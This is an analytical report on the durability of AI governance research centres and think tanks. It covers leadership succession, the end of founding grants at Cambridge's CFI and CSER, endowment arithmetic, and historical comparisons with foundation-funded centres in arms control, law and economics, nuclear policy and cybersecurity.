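| GovAI, 2021 | Dafoe, for DeepMind | Garfinkel | Researcher since the Yale group |
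| AI Now, 2021–22 | Whittaker, for the Federal Trade Commission | Kak and Myers West | Former staff |

Every successor in the table had already worked for the organisation. They knew the staff and the funders, and most could start without a long search. Some organisations can manage with an outsider. Matheny went to RAND from the White House, but RAND has many layers of managers and long-standing government contracts, so unlike most groups of 15 people, it can run for months while a new president learns the job.

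The founders also left for attractive jobs, apparently on good terms, so the cases are encouraging but not very representative. Founders who burn out, fall ill or lose a dispute with their host are less likely to leave a deputy ready and a funder willing to wait. At the Future of Humanity Institute, nobody replaced Bostrom as director before the host closed it. The Global Priorities Institute replaced its founding director but still closed two years later, so a successor is not enough if the money or the host's support is missing.

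CSET and GovAI both had a funder willing to support the new leader. A funder that makes its grant conditional on the founder staying, as some investors do with the managers of private funds, can cause the collapse it wants to prevent. Once staff hear that the founder may leave, they know they may lose their salaries, and the best of them will start looking for other jobs.

A funder can promise to pay for another year after a founder leaves. For a centre that spends £2m a year, the promise costs at most £2m, and only if the founder leaves and the funder would otherwise have stopped paying. If the chance of both is 10%, the expected cost is £200,000. In return, the funder can ask the centre to name a deputy who meets the host's rules and to let that person run part of the work now. At a university, the host should agree in writing that the deputy can hold the grant, because a dean may be much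 less flexible after the founder has resigned.

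## What happens when the founding grant ends?

Institutions seldom replace a founding grant with a single new source of funding. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge had a ten-year, £10m grant that ended in October 2026, and the university has announced no grant of similar size to replace it. The centre is still open because Cambridge has given it some permanent teaching posts, and most of its other researchers depend on project grants. An independent think tank rarely has students whose fees could justify such posts, so it needs reserves, contracts or another donor.

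### What replaced £1m a year

CFI's founders knew that its founding grant would last only ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that they would "aim to build longer-lasting funding on top of this". He was then running the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where the proposal had started, and he expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

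The Leverhulme Trust pays its research centres up to £1m a year for five to ten years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call*, so CFI received the maximum. Winning a second grant of this kind would be hard. Bournemouth University tells its applicants that new centres shouldn't duplicate existing work on a comparable scale, and a Cambridge proposal for a centre on AI and society would look a lot like CFI.

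Inflation also reduced the grant's value. British consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between 2016 and 2026, so if the trust paid £1m every year, the last payment bought about as much as £700,000 would have in 2016.

Even at the start, £1m probably didn't cover the full cost. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for staff who want to bid in the next round, assumes the trust will pay to cover at most a third of a centre leader's teaching, and only for three years. It suggests the university provide about one doctoral studentship for every £1m of grant, and asks departments to accept a loss of at least 10%. If Cambridge accepted similar terms, it had already been subsidising CFI for a decade when it had to decide whether to pay for more.

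Smaller grants now pay for much of the research. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds a programme on AI, social justice and sustainability that CFI runs with the University of Bonn, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a study of how different cultures imagine AI, the university reported. Both grants are restricted and began while the Leverhulme money was still coming in, so they don't fully replace it.

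CFI is also looking for new donors. The University of Cambridge invites support from philanthropists and companies on its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. By contrast, GovAI, one of the field's main think tanks, refuses donations from for-profit organisations.

### Three centres in one institute

Intentionally or not, Cambridge prepared CFI for the end of the grant by making it part of a larger institute. In November 2023 it launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which combined CFI and CSER with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The third centre builds AI systems as well as studying them. One of its doctoral students, for example, was working on software that lets people with motor disabilities type with their eyes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*.

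The Centre for Human-Inspired AI called the institute an "umbrella structure" under which each centre would continue its own work. The centres still have their own directors but share an institute manager, who oversees budgets, recruitment and grant administration. The manager's job is permanent and covers annual spending of about £6m, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). £1m a year from Leverhulme would be about a sixth of that spending. Losing it could badly damage CFI without forcing the institute to close.

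The institute is also small enough for its host, the School of Arts and Humanities, to manage. The school has 700 staff and an annual budget of more than £45m, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026). The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, outgrew the Oxford faculty that was supposed to administer it.

Sharing an institute is also risky, because CFI would lose its home if Cambridge closed the whole institute, as University College London did with its Institute of Advanced Studies.

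### How a degree pays for a professor

CFI started teaching well before its grant ended. By November 2023 its part-time master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, and it had just launched a full-time MPhil (a one-year master's degree) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Students can now apply to continue to CFI's doctoral programme, according to the University of Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has followed with an MPhil in global risk and resilience, and planned to admit the first students in October 2025.

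Students pay their fees to the university, which keeps part of the money for central services. If an MPhil has 25 students who pay an average of £20,000 each, and the university keeps half, the centre gets £250,000. An assistant professor on £52,000 costs about £67,000 with pension and national insurance contributions, so the course can pay for three and leave £49,000 for other costs. If enrolment falls to 18, the centre gets £180,000, which is less than the three professors cost. CFI also has to share the income from its part-time course with Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, because they run it together.

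In December 2024, 22 months before the Leverhulme grant's tenth anniversary, Cambridge advertised a permanent post at CFI in the social science of AI (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI*, 2024). The opening "reflects student demand for tuition and supervision", according to the fuller job description (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*). The job lasts until retirement if the professor passes a five-year probation. A second permanent post from the same round was in ethical design (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*).

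Cambridge hasn't published the accounts for these posts, so we can't tell whether fees cover them in full. But it created the posts while the founding grant was still running, so the new professors had time to start before it ended. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that they were among six assistant professors who joined the three centres.

Most of the institute's jobs advertised since then have been temporary.

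| Post | Advertised | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistant professors, CFI | December 2024 | Permanent |
| Assistant professor in global risk, CSER | December 2025 | Three years in the first instance |
| Researcher on attitudes to digital minds, CFI | February 2026 | Two years |
| Researcher on evidence in policymaking, CSER | Spring 2026 | Until July 2029 |
| Institute manager | June 2026 | Permanent |
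| Researcher in neuroscience and AI | August 2026 | Fixed term |

The CSER professorship is the most interesting of these because the job is much like the permanent ones at CFI. The professor designs and teaches modules, supervises master's students and does research. But the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) limits the initial funding to three years. CSER's degree had taken its first students two months earlier, so the university may have wanted to see whether the degree would keep attracting students. The university may also have had less money than the year before.

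A permanent professor can then attract grants for temporary staff. Lucius Caviola, who took the social science post, leads a project on how people judge the moral status of AI systems. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered a two-year post on the project with no teaching duties. If the project's grant ends, the researcher may have to leave, but Caviola can stay and apply for another grant.

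### What the centres study now

In the 2015 announcement, CFI's agenda centred on the long-term safety of AI but also included nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The university's fundraising page still lists long-term risks, alongside feminist AI, injustice, consciousness, democracy and the natural environment. CFI now studies AI and society in general, and a funder who wants research on how to regulate the most advanced models would be supporting a small part of its work.

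Teaching is probably one reason for this breadth, since students on an ethics course want to learn about more than catastrophic risk. Teaching also affects whom the centre can hire. The job description for the social science post lists ten duties, of which five concern teaching or recruiting students and one is to conduct original research. A governance funder might want a specialist in verifying arms-control agreements, but she would also have to teach research methods to master's students.

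But the centre's interests were already broad before its teaching grew. Of the ten early projects Price describes, some dealt with how to align AI with human values, while others covered democracy and the stories people tell about AI. Different grants and new staff would have changed the agenda even if CFI had never taught anyone.

Project grants can draw research away from a centre's founding subject. CSER's post on evidence in policymaking is part of a programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder. The researcher will help local authorities use academic evidence, and the job description lists expertise in risk or AI as desirable, not essential. The work is useful and keeps another researcher at CSER until 2029, but it is not closely related to human extinction, which CSER was set up to study.

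### Who succeeded the founders

Huw Price was CFI's first academic director. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, now holds that post. He joined at the beginning, in 2016, as executive director, according to the University of Cambridge. He also runs the Institute for Technology and Humanity jointly with Anna Korhonen, who directs the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute's *Dr Rachel Adams* announced that Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, would be executive director while Cave ran the institute.

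CSER has struggled more. Price founded it with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and it has since had several leaders. In 2023 it recruited the historian Matthew Connelly from Columbia University as director. $1m from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, helped to fund the job for five years. CSER could not have recruited a director without this support, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

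By October 2024, about 15 months after Connelly started, Cambridge was looking for another director. Even a grant that guarantees a director's salary can't ensure that the director stays. The new post was initially for one year, and its duties included efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", according to the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024). S. M. Amadae, who has tenure at the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*.

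CFI's executive directorship is also temporary. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover)* advertises the job as three days a week for one year from January 2026. Both centres have therefore advertised leadership jobs that are less secure than those of CFI's new assistant professors. That is awkward for fundraising, because a donor considering a five-year grant will want to know who will be in charge in the third year.

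### What would make £1m a year permanent?

An endowment is a sum that a university or charity invests so that it can spend the returns. The required size is the annual spending divided by the payout rate, which is the share of the fund spent each year. At a 4% payout rate, spending £1m a year requires an endowment of £1m / 0.04 = £25m.

| Payout rate | Endowment needed for £1m a year | Annual income from £10m |
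|---|---|---|
| 3% | £33.3m | £300,000 |
| 4% | £25m | £400,000 |
| 5% | £20m | £500,000 |

An endowment's income keeps its value only if the investments earn the payout rate plus inflation, after fees. With 2% inflation, a 4% payout needs a return of about 6%. If returns stay lower for long, the centre has to cut spending or let the endowment shrink in real terms. To match what £1m bought in 2016, CFI would need about £1.4m a year today, which would require an endowment of £35m at a 4% payout.

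Leverhulme's £10m could not have funded the centre permanently, even if the trust had paid it all on the first day. If Cambridge had invested the money at 4% above inflation and spent £1m a year in 2016 prices, it would have run out after 13 years. If Cambridge had spent only the returns, it would have had £400,000 a year indefinitely, enough for a few professors and a small office but not for ten postdoctoral researchers in four universities.

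Cambridge made the second choice with a different £10m gift, which the Peter Bennett Foundation gave to help turn an existing policy institute into a full department, the Bennett School of Public Policy. According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department of Public Policy* (2024), the money goes into an endowment whose income can pay for the head of department, two lectureships and visiting fellowships. The university promised matching investment and expected growth in postgraduate teaching to help pay for the rest, so the school still needs students.

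The Bennett rules also protect the money when a post is vacant. The fund's managers can carry unspent income into later years, but must spend it on the same purposes. This would stop a university from using the money elsewhere during a hiring freeze, though it wouldn't prevent the freeze itself. All three managers hold posts in the university, so the donor has given up most of his control.

Funders have stronger reasons than a lack of money not to endow an AI governance centre. A £25m endowment would be about half the size of Coefficient Giving's latest three-year renewal for Epoch AI, which was $68m. But a funder who thinks the next five years matter most would rather spend £25m on £5m of research a year until 2031 than on £1m a year in perpetuity. An endowment also keeps funding a centre that has stopped doing good work.

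### Two efforts that ended

In January 2017 a group of donors created a $27m fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, gave $10m each. The money supported a joint initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The two institutions did research and made grants to others. The money also supported the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash.

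The initiative's last prominent round of grants, in 2019, gave $750,000 to seven projects on AI and the news. Joi Ito, who ran the Media Lab, resigned that September over donations the lab had taken from Jeffrey Epstein. The initiative faded after that, and no donor replaced the original fund on the same scale. Both host centres survived, since each was much older than the initiative and had other income. Berkman Klein, for example, had received $15m from the businessman Michael Klein in 2016.

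The initiative paid for research that people still cite, and its hosts didn't have to dismiss a whole organisation when it ended. But it left no permanent AI governance team for officials to go to later. A donor who wants such a team needs to fund posts as well as projects.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had no host institution to support it if its funding ran out. It started in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules, and the next year it published a model bill that would have required permits for the most advanced AI systems. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations because the money was nearly gone, and the centre closed that year.

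Green-Lowe's explanation was that the field's funders put too much into research and too little into advocacy, and that few of their staff had experience in politics. This explanation has some merit. Coefficient roughly doubled its spending on AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, so funding for the field was growing when the centre ran out of money. But funders may have supported advocacy and doubted this group, whose bill went far beyond what Congress was ready to pass. They have said little in public about their reasons.

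An advocacy group also has fewer possible donors than a research group. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, and companies are unlikely to pay for a campaign that would make them apply for permits. A university would not have been a realistic home for the centre either, because few universities would let a unit spend most of its time lobbying for one bill.

### When the funder fails

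Sometimes a grant ends because its funder collapses. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, launched in February 2022 and had committed about $160m by September. In November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

Some grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting money that never arrived. Others had received their money but might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover certain payments made in the two years before a company filed for bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, the charity that handled some of the Global Priorities Institute's funding, agreed to repay about $26.8m, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5m, and FTX's estate went to court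 for information about it.

Suppose a think tank spends £2m a year and has £600,000 in reserve. Its funder has failed after paying it £500,000, which it has spent, and promising £1m more. If the funder's estate recovers the £500,000, the think tank's reserve falls to £100,000, less than three weeks' spending, and it also loses the promised £1m. If the grant had been for a university centre, the university would have to answer the claim, because it signed the grant agreement. It could afford to, though it might later take the money out of the centre's budget.

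Open Philanthropy invited applications from organisations that had lost FTX money, which probably saved some of them. It also paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much it could afford. FTX's collapse removed one of the field's largest donors and made the surviving organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The next wave of donors may be similarly vulnerable, since much of their wealth will be in the shares of a few AI companies.

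### What each home can fall back on

| Source | University centre | Independent think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Seldom its own, but the host can pay salaries between grants | Whatever it has saved, mostly from general support |
| Teaching | Degree fees, after the university's share | Little, unless it sells training |
| Contracts | Public research grants and government projects | Government contracts, for the few that can win them |
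| New donors | Help from a fundraising office that also serves other departments | The director's and board's own contacts |

Reserves are the quickest of these to use. Suppose a think tank spends £2m a year, has £1m saved, and loses a funder who provided 80% of its income. With £400,000 a year still coming in, its savings last seven and a half months. If it cuts spending by a third immediately, they last almost 13 months, before any redundancy payments. A board that delays the cuts in the hope of a new grant can lose much of that extra time. CSET now has to renew or replace its founding funding, which is on a larger scale. It is part of Georgetown, but the university hasn't publicly promised to cover the salaries.

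Teaching is a slower way to replace a grant. CFI's first degree began four or five years into its grant, and the permanent posts came about four years after that. A centre that waits until the last year of its grant to plan a degree will probably be too late, because it has to get the course approved, recruit students and convince the university that students will keep enrolling. Few think tanks can award degrees. RAND can, through its own graduate school, but it relies much more on government contracts than on the school.

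Contracts last only as long as the client wants the work, and the client usually decides the topic. A small think tank may also struggle to bid for them, since a government department can take months to choose a supplier and often pays after the work is done. An organisation therefore needs some reserves before it can rely on contracts.

A founding funder can make this easier by reducing its payments gradually. Instead of paying £1m a year for ten years, it could pay £1m a year for eight years and then £800,000, £600,000, £400,000 and £200,000. The total is still £10m, but the centre is funded for 12 years, and in each of the last four it has to raise £200,000 more than the year before, about the cost of three assistant professors.

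## How long have research centres in older fields lasted?

University centres in older fields have often survived after the foundation that started them stopped funding them, especially if it left them an endowment. Independent think tanks in the same fields have mostly survived too, so the record favours universities less than it first seems to. No AI governance centre is several decades old yet, so the best comparisons are fields where a large foundation paid for research and then stopped. Arms control, law and economics, nuclear policy and cybersecurity policy all have good records of what happened afterwards.

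### Ford's arms control centres

In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5m for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty worried that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. Harvard got $3m and Cornell $400,000 over five years. MIT and Stanford received grants at about the same time.

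Ford later endowed several of these centres. Harvard's centre received $4m in 1977, or about $22m in today's money. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said in The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* that the endowment would free the centre from "job shop" government contracts and "soft" annual grants. Stanford's arms control programme received its endowment in 1978, and the university finished matching it in 1983, according to CISAC, the centre that grew out of the programme.

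All four centres are still open after more than 50 years. If each had faced a 2% chance of closing every year, the chance of all four lasting 52 years would have been 0.98^208, or about 1.5%, so their yearly risk was probably lower than 2%.

Endowments are a likely reason Harvard's Belfer Center has lasted, because Ford and most other foundations lost interest in its subject when the Cold War ended. But Harvard also wanted the centre, which was the first of six that the Kennedy School planned, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. The Belfer Center's *Our History* says that a second donor, the Belfer family, gave it a new endowment in 1997, when it took its present name.

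Cornell was less generous to its centre. In 1978 Ford gave the university's Peace Studies Program a $500,000 endowment, on condition that Cornell add $250,000. Cornell also had to pay the programme $30,000 a year, which would be nearly $150,000 today, and increase the amount over time. It never made the annual payments, though it provided some offices and administrative help. In 1983 a Cornell vice-president wrote in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment. A written agreement evidently does little to make a university pay unless someone outside the university checks whether it has.

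Among independent groups from the same period, the Arms Control Association, which started in Washington in 1971, is still open. The Center for Defense Information, which retired military officers set up at about the same time, joined the Project On Government Oversight in 2012. Neither had an endowment like Harvard's, so any difference between how long they and the Ford centres lasted could be due to the endowment as much as to being part of a university.

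### Olin's law and economics programmes

Law and economics uses economic theory to work out what legal rules do, such as whether making companies pay for accidents leads to fewer of them. The John M. Olin Foundation, which supported free-market causes, spent more than $68m on the field before closing in 2005, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The foundation closed deliberately because its founder wanted it gone within a generation, fearing that later trustees would spend his money on causes he disliked.

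The foundation made large gifts to law schools as it wound down. Blenkinsopp reported in *Law School Gets $10 Million Gift* that Harvard's Olin Center received $10m in 2003, and that its director, Steven Shavell, hoped to make the money last "a good many years". The centre was still open in 2026 and ran a discussion paper series, conferences and a programme on corporate governance, according to Harvard Law School. Stanford received a final $3m. Its Olin programme, which began in 1987, still holds seminars and awards student fellowships, according to Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*.

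These programmes are cheap to keep going. Shavell already had a Harvard professorship, so the centre needed money for students, visitors and conferences but not for his salary. An AI governance centre that employs 15 researchers on temporary contracts would lose most of what its funder paid for if it shrank to a seminar series.

In 1974, Olin made one of its earliest grants in the field, $100,000 for a centre that Henry Manne ran at the University of Miami. The centre moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University, where it still operates. So a university centre can survive leaving its university if another one will host it.

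Olin discontinued other programmes while it was still making grants. It spent more than $500,000 each on programmes at Duke and the University of Pennsylvania before ending them, according to a press profile quoted by the legal philosopher Leiter (2005). Olin also supported think tanks, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Manhattan Institute. All three are still open, but each had many other donors, so Olin's closure didn't test them much.

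Law and economics moved away from what Olin wanted. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, by the political scientist Steven Teles, describes how the field became more mainstream. The field came to have more moderate liberals than free-marketeers, according to a summary of the book in *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*. Tenure helps explain this, because a donor can't choose a tenured professor's successor or stop her from changing her mind.

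The economist Robert Litan was more pessimistic, saying that law and economics had lost its momentum and funding and had become very mathematical and hard to understand, according to Fortune's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008). But Litan was promoting a new initiative to revive the field, which gave him a reason to describe a decline. The Harvard and Stanford programmes have lasted another 18 years.

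### MacArthur leaves nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation's exit is a harder test because it stopped funding many organisations at once and no other foundation in the field was its size. It spent $460m on nuclear security over three decades, then another $100m between 2015 and 2020, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final funding round of about $30m. It explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it could not see how to reach the programme's ambitious goals in the time it had set.

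MacArthur gave $12.8m of the final funding to ten organisations it considered essential to the field. Some were independent, such as the Carnegie Endowment, the Stimson Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Others belonged to universities, such as Harvard's Managing the Atom project and the Middlebury Institute in California, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger, More Diverse Nuclear Field*.

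All ten tried to raise new money, and nearly half had found at least some by mid-2024, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Most still worried about keeping up their current work. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while a couple were confident. The evaluators didn't publish separate results for universities and think tanks, so the study doesn't show which coped better.

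Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5m a year after 2023, allowing for new funders such as Longview. That is much less than the roughly $17m a year that MacArthur gave from 2015 to 2020. Grantees' worries two years after her estimate suggest that either the gap was larger than she expected or even $5m was hard to replace.

A centre's endowment may do little for a particular team within it. Harvard's Managing the Atom project is part of the Belfer Center, which Ford and the Belfer family had both endowed, yet MacArthur still counted the project among the organisations that needed help. The endowment keeps the centre open, but the director can spend her flexible money on climate or Ukraine and leave the nuclear researchers to find their own grants.

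In August 2025 Middlebury College announced that it would end the institute's residential graduate programmes, which were losing money. The institute's nuclear researchers will lose the graduate school around them for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Stimson and Carnegie do not face this risk because they have no degree programmes.

MacArthur did make one small part of its support permanent. In 2021 it gave Stanford's arms control centre $1m to fund one nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation*. A 4% annual payout would provide $80,000 per fellow, roughly a year's salary for a young researcher.

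An earlier MacArthur programme tried to create permanent posts instead. From 2002 it offered to pay for scientists to work on security policy, provided that universities kept funding the posts afterwards. Many universities used the money for posts they already had, though Cornell created a new one. A funder who wants to add a professor, like the one Cambridge recently added in AI ethics, therefore has to check that the post wouldn't have existed anyway.

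### Hewlett's three cybersecurity centres

The Hewlett Foundation's cyber programme is probably the closest match to AI governance, because it dealt with a fast-moving technology and one foundation supplied much of the money. In November 2014, according to MIT News, Hewlett gave $15m each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, to start centres for cybersecurity policy. The programme ended in 2023, having spent $163.6m over ten years.

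Inside Philanthropy's *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014) argued that the big grants should go to think tanks rather than universities. Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of network building* (2018) found that the three university grants had "less clear" results than some smaller ones, partly because they needed more time. One of these smaller grants, $380,000 to a Harvard centre, had already produced an influential report on encryption. From 2017 Hewlett also gave larger and more flexible grants to four main think tanks: the Carnegie Endowment, the R Street Institute, Georgetown's CSET and the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva.

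As the programme ended, many people interviewed for Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) were confident that the university centres would endure. The evaluators were unsure whether the think tanks had enough money to last. Many of these forecasts came from grantees, and three years is long enough to begin checking them.

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is still active after 11 years, but it has not made its second most senior job, deputy director, permanent. In April 2026 it advertised the post as a two-year contract to help lead its work on cyber and AI security. The duties include "securing new multi-million-dollar grants", according to UC Berkeley's *Deputy Director (0378U)* (2026).

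It is harder to tell whether MIT's centre, which became the Internet Policy Research Initiative, is still active. In 2021 it needed another $1m from Hewlett to keep going while MIT settled its long-term funding, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. In July 2026 MIT's course catalogue still had a page for it, *Internet Policy Research Initiative*, but its host laboratory, MIT CSAIL, had last updated its own page of the same name in February 2019. Neither page is good evidence that the centre is active, because a university can leave a page online for years after the work has slowed or stopped.

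Stanford opened a Cyber Policy Center in June 2019, near the end of the five years that Hewlett's first MIT grant covered. *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), published by the centre, lists Hewlett among the centre's funders and the Internet Observatory, which later lost most of its staff, among its original programmes. In September 2025 the centre became the Tech Impact and Policy Center, with "a broader scope", according to the Cyber Policy Center's archived site. It now describes its purpose as advancing human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI, which may be a better subject for 2026 but is very different from cybersecurity.

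The think tanks have done at least as well so far. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Archives* shows that its cybersecurity programme was active in June 2026. The CyberPeace Institute helped run a discussion of cyber governance in March 2026, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *CyberPeace Conversations* (2026). Carnegie and CSET are also open, though CSET has to replace its own founding grant.

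If MIT's centre counts as open, all seven of Hewlett's main university and think tank grantees have survived the foundation's exit. This is weaker evidence of durability than it sounds, because if each had a one-in-four chance of closing within three years, all seven would still survive about 13% of the time (0.75^7).

Hewlett's size may have made its exit harder for the grantees. Some people told Informing Change that other foundations had stayed away because Hewlett's large early grants made their money seem unnecessary. Coefficient Giving could discourage other funders of AI governance in the same way, and its commitments are far larger.

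### The four fields compared

| Funder and field | Money | Exit | University recipients | Think tanks in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, arms control | $4.5m set aside in 1973, then endowments | Around the end of the Cold War | Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Cornell open | Arms Control Association open; Center for Defense Information merged |
| Olin, law and economics | More than $68m | 2005 | Harvard, Stanford and George Mason open; Duke and Pennsylvania discontinued | American Enterprise Institute, Heritage and Manhattan Institute open |
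| MacArthur, nuclear policy | $100m in 2015–2020, then $30m | 2023 | Managing the Atom open; Middlebury ending graduate programmes | Carnegie, Stimson and Nuclear Threat Initiative open |
| Hewlett, cybersecurity | $163.6m, including $45m for three centres | 2023 | Berkeley open; MIT unclear; Stanford broader and renamed | Carnegie, R Street and CyberPeace Institute open; CSET, at Georgetown, also open |

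Universities look strongest in the two oldest fields, where funders left endowments or large final gifts. In the two recent fields, where most of the money was meant to be spent rather than invested, there is no visible difference between universities and think tanks. This fits the idea that the form of funding matters more than the type of institution, though four fields are too few to prove it. An endowed think tank can last just as long as a university centre, and the Carnegie Endowment, endowed in 1910, is older than any university centre in the table.

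### Closure rates

Nobody seems to have published a reliable closure rate for think tanks. The best-known count was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania. The last edition, in January 2021, counted 11,175 think tanks worldwide. A closure rate can't be worked out from a total, which is the same whether none close or 500 close and 500 open. McGann died later that year, and nobody at the university continued the index.

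Research on nonprofits in general is the next best source. Teresa Harrison and Christopher Laincz (2008) found that American nonprofits open and close at much lower rates than companies. A think tank can keep going with two staff and a small grant, whereas investors would probably shut down a company in that condition. The measured closure rate may also be too low, because tax records miss many of the smallest groups, which probably close most often.

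If 3% of organisations close each year, 74% survive for ten years but only 22% survive for 50. In practice, the risk of closure is usually higher for young organisations, and most AI governance think tanks are less than ten years old.

One unusually good study of how long university research centres last comes from engineering. The National Science Foundation pays for its Engineering Research Centers for about ten years and then expects them to support themselves. James Williams and Courtland Lewis surveyed the centres that had completed their funding and reported in 2010 that about four in five were still operating. That rate is probably higher than a governance centre can expect, because engineering centres can charge companies for membership and because the survey left out centres that the foundation stopped funding early after a poor review.

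### Why survivors are easier to find

Centres that are still open publicise their history through their websites, press offices and anniversaries, such as the Belfer Center's 50th in 2023. After a centre closes, nobody writes its history unless former staff do, as they did for FHI.

Sympathetic histories also focus on the recipients that succeeded. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association for donors, names eight law schools where Olin endowed centres, but leaves out Duke and Pennsylvania. With those two included, Olin gave up on at least two programmes out of ten. An account of Ford's programme has a similar gap. The programme's first grants, in 1973, went to the Graduate Institute in Geneva as well as to American universities, but the economist Carl Kaysen, recalling the programme 25 years later, named only Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and MIT.

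The remedy is to start from a list made when the grants were awarded, such as a foundation's annual report, and look up every name on it. Hewlett's seven main grantees are a small example. Researchers could use Coefficient Giving's grants database to do the same for AI governance in ten years, including any groups forgotten by then.

Even a complete list doesn't show that a centre's home caused its survival, because founders and funders choose the home. Suppose that organisations with strong founders survive 90% of the time and those with weak founders 50% of the time, whether they are in a university or independent. If eight of ten university founders are strong but only four of ten think tank founders are, 82% of the university centres will survive and 66% of the think tanks, a 16-point gap due entirely to the difference in founders.

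The bias could go in either direction. Ford and Hewlett chose some of the richest universities in the world, which makes university centres look safer than they would be at a typical university. But a founder who expects trouble with a dean may start a think tank instead, which keeps some of the riskiest projects out of the university record.

### When the name and the work separate

Survival is also hard to define. In *Beyond Academic Departments* (1972), Stanley Ikenberry and Renee Friedman described "shadow" institutes, which exist on paper but have no regular staff or budget. Universities have little reason to remove them, because keeping an unused name costs nothing and a professor may want to revive it for a grant application.

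Few centres become that empty, but many shrink. Harvard's Journalist's Resource, which helps reporters use academic research, lost its funding and announced in February 2026 that it was cutting its programme director and managing editor. Three staff remain and the name hasn't changed, according to The Objective's *Journalist's Resource downsizes* (2026). A survey that recorded only whether projects were still open would count it as a full success despite these cuts.

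An organisation can also change its name and continue its work. The World Economic Forum's *Protect.ngo* lists the CyberPeace Institute under a new name, with the same mission of helping victims of cyberattacks. A researcher who searched only for the old name could wrongly conclude that it had closed.

Some endings are planned. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center set up an institute on social media as a three-year "pop-up". A team at the University of Massachusetts working on public alternatives to commercial social media decided it had done what it could inside a university. It received a grant to finish its work and move some projects to new homes, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Some former leaders of closed nonprofits in Minnesota told Mark Hager and colleagues (1996) that their organisation had completed its mission.

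A centre that closes can also continue somewhere else. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the policy-relevant work of its Center of International Studies. With support from the Rockefeller Foundation, the centre moved to Princeton, and many of the Yale professors went with it. This would count as a closure at Yale, though many of the same people kept working together. FHI's former staff are more scattered, but GovAI and other groups that began there continue parts of its research.

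A funder who cares about the research would learn more by following people than institutions. She could list everyone whose salary a grant paid in one year and check ten years later how many still worked on the subject, wherever they were employed. This would also reveal losses that a count of open centres misses, because people can leave a field while their employers stay open. In the nuclear field, a few grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.
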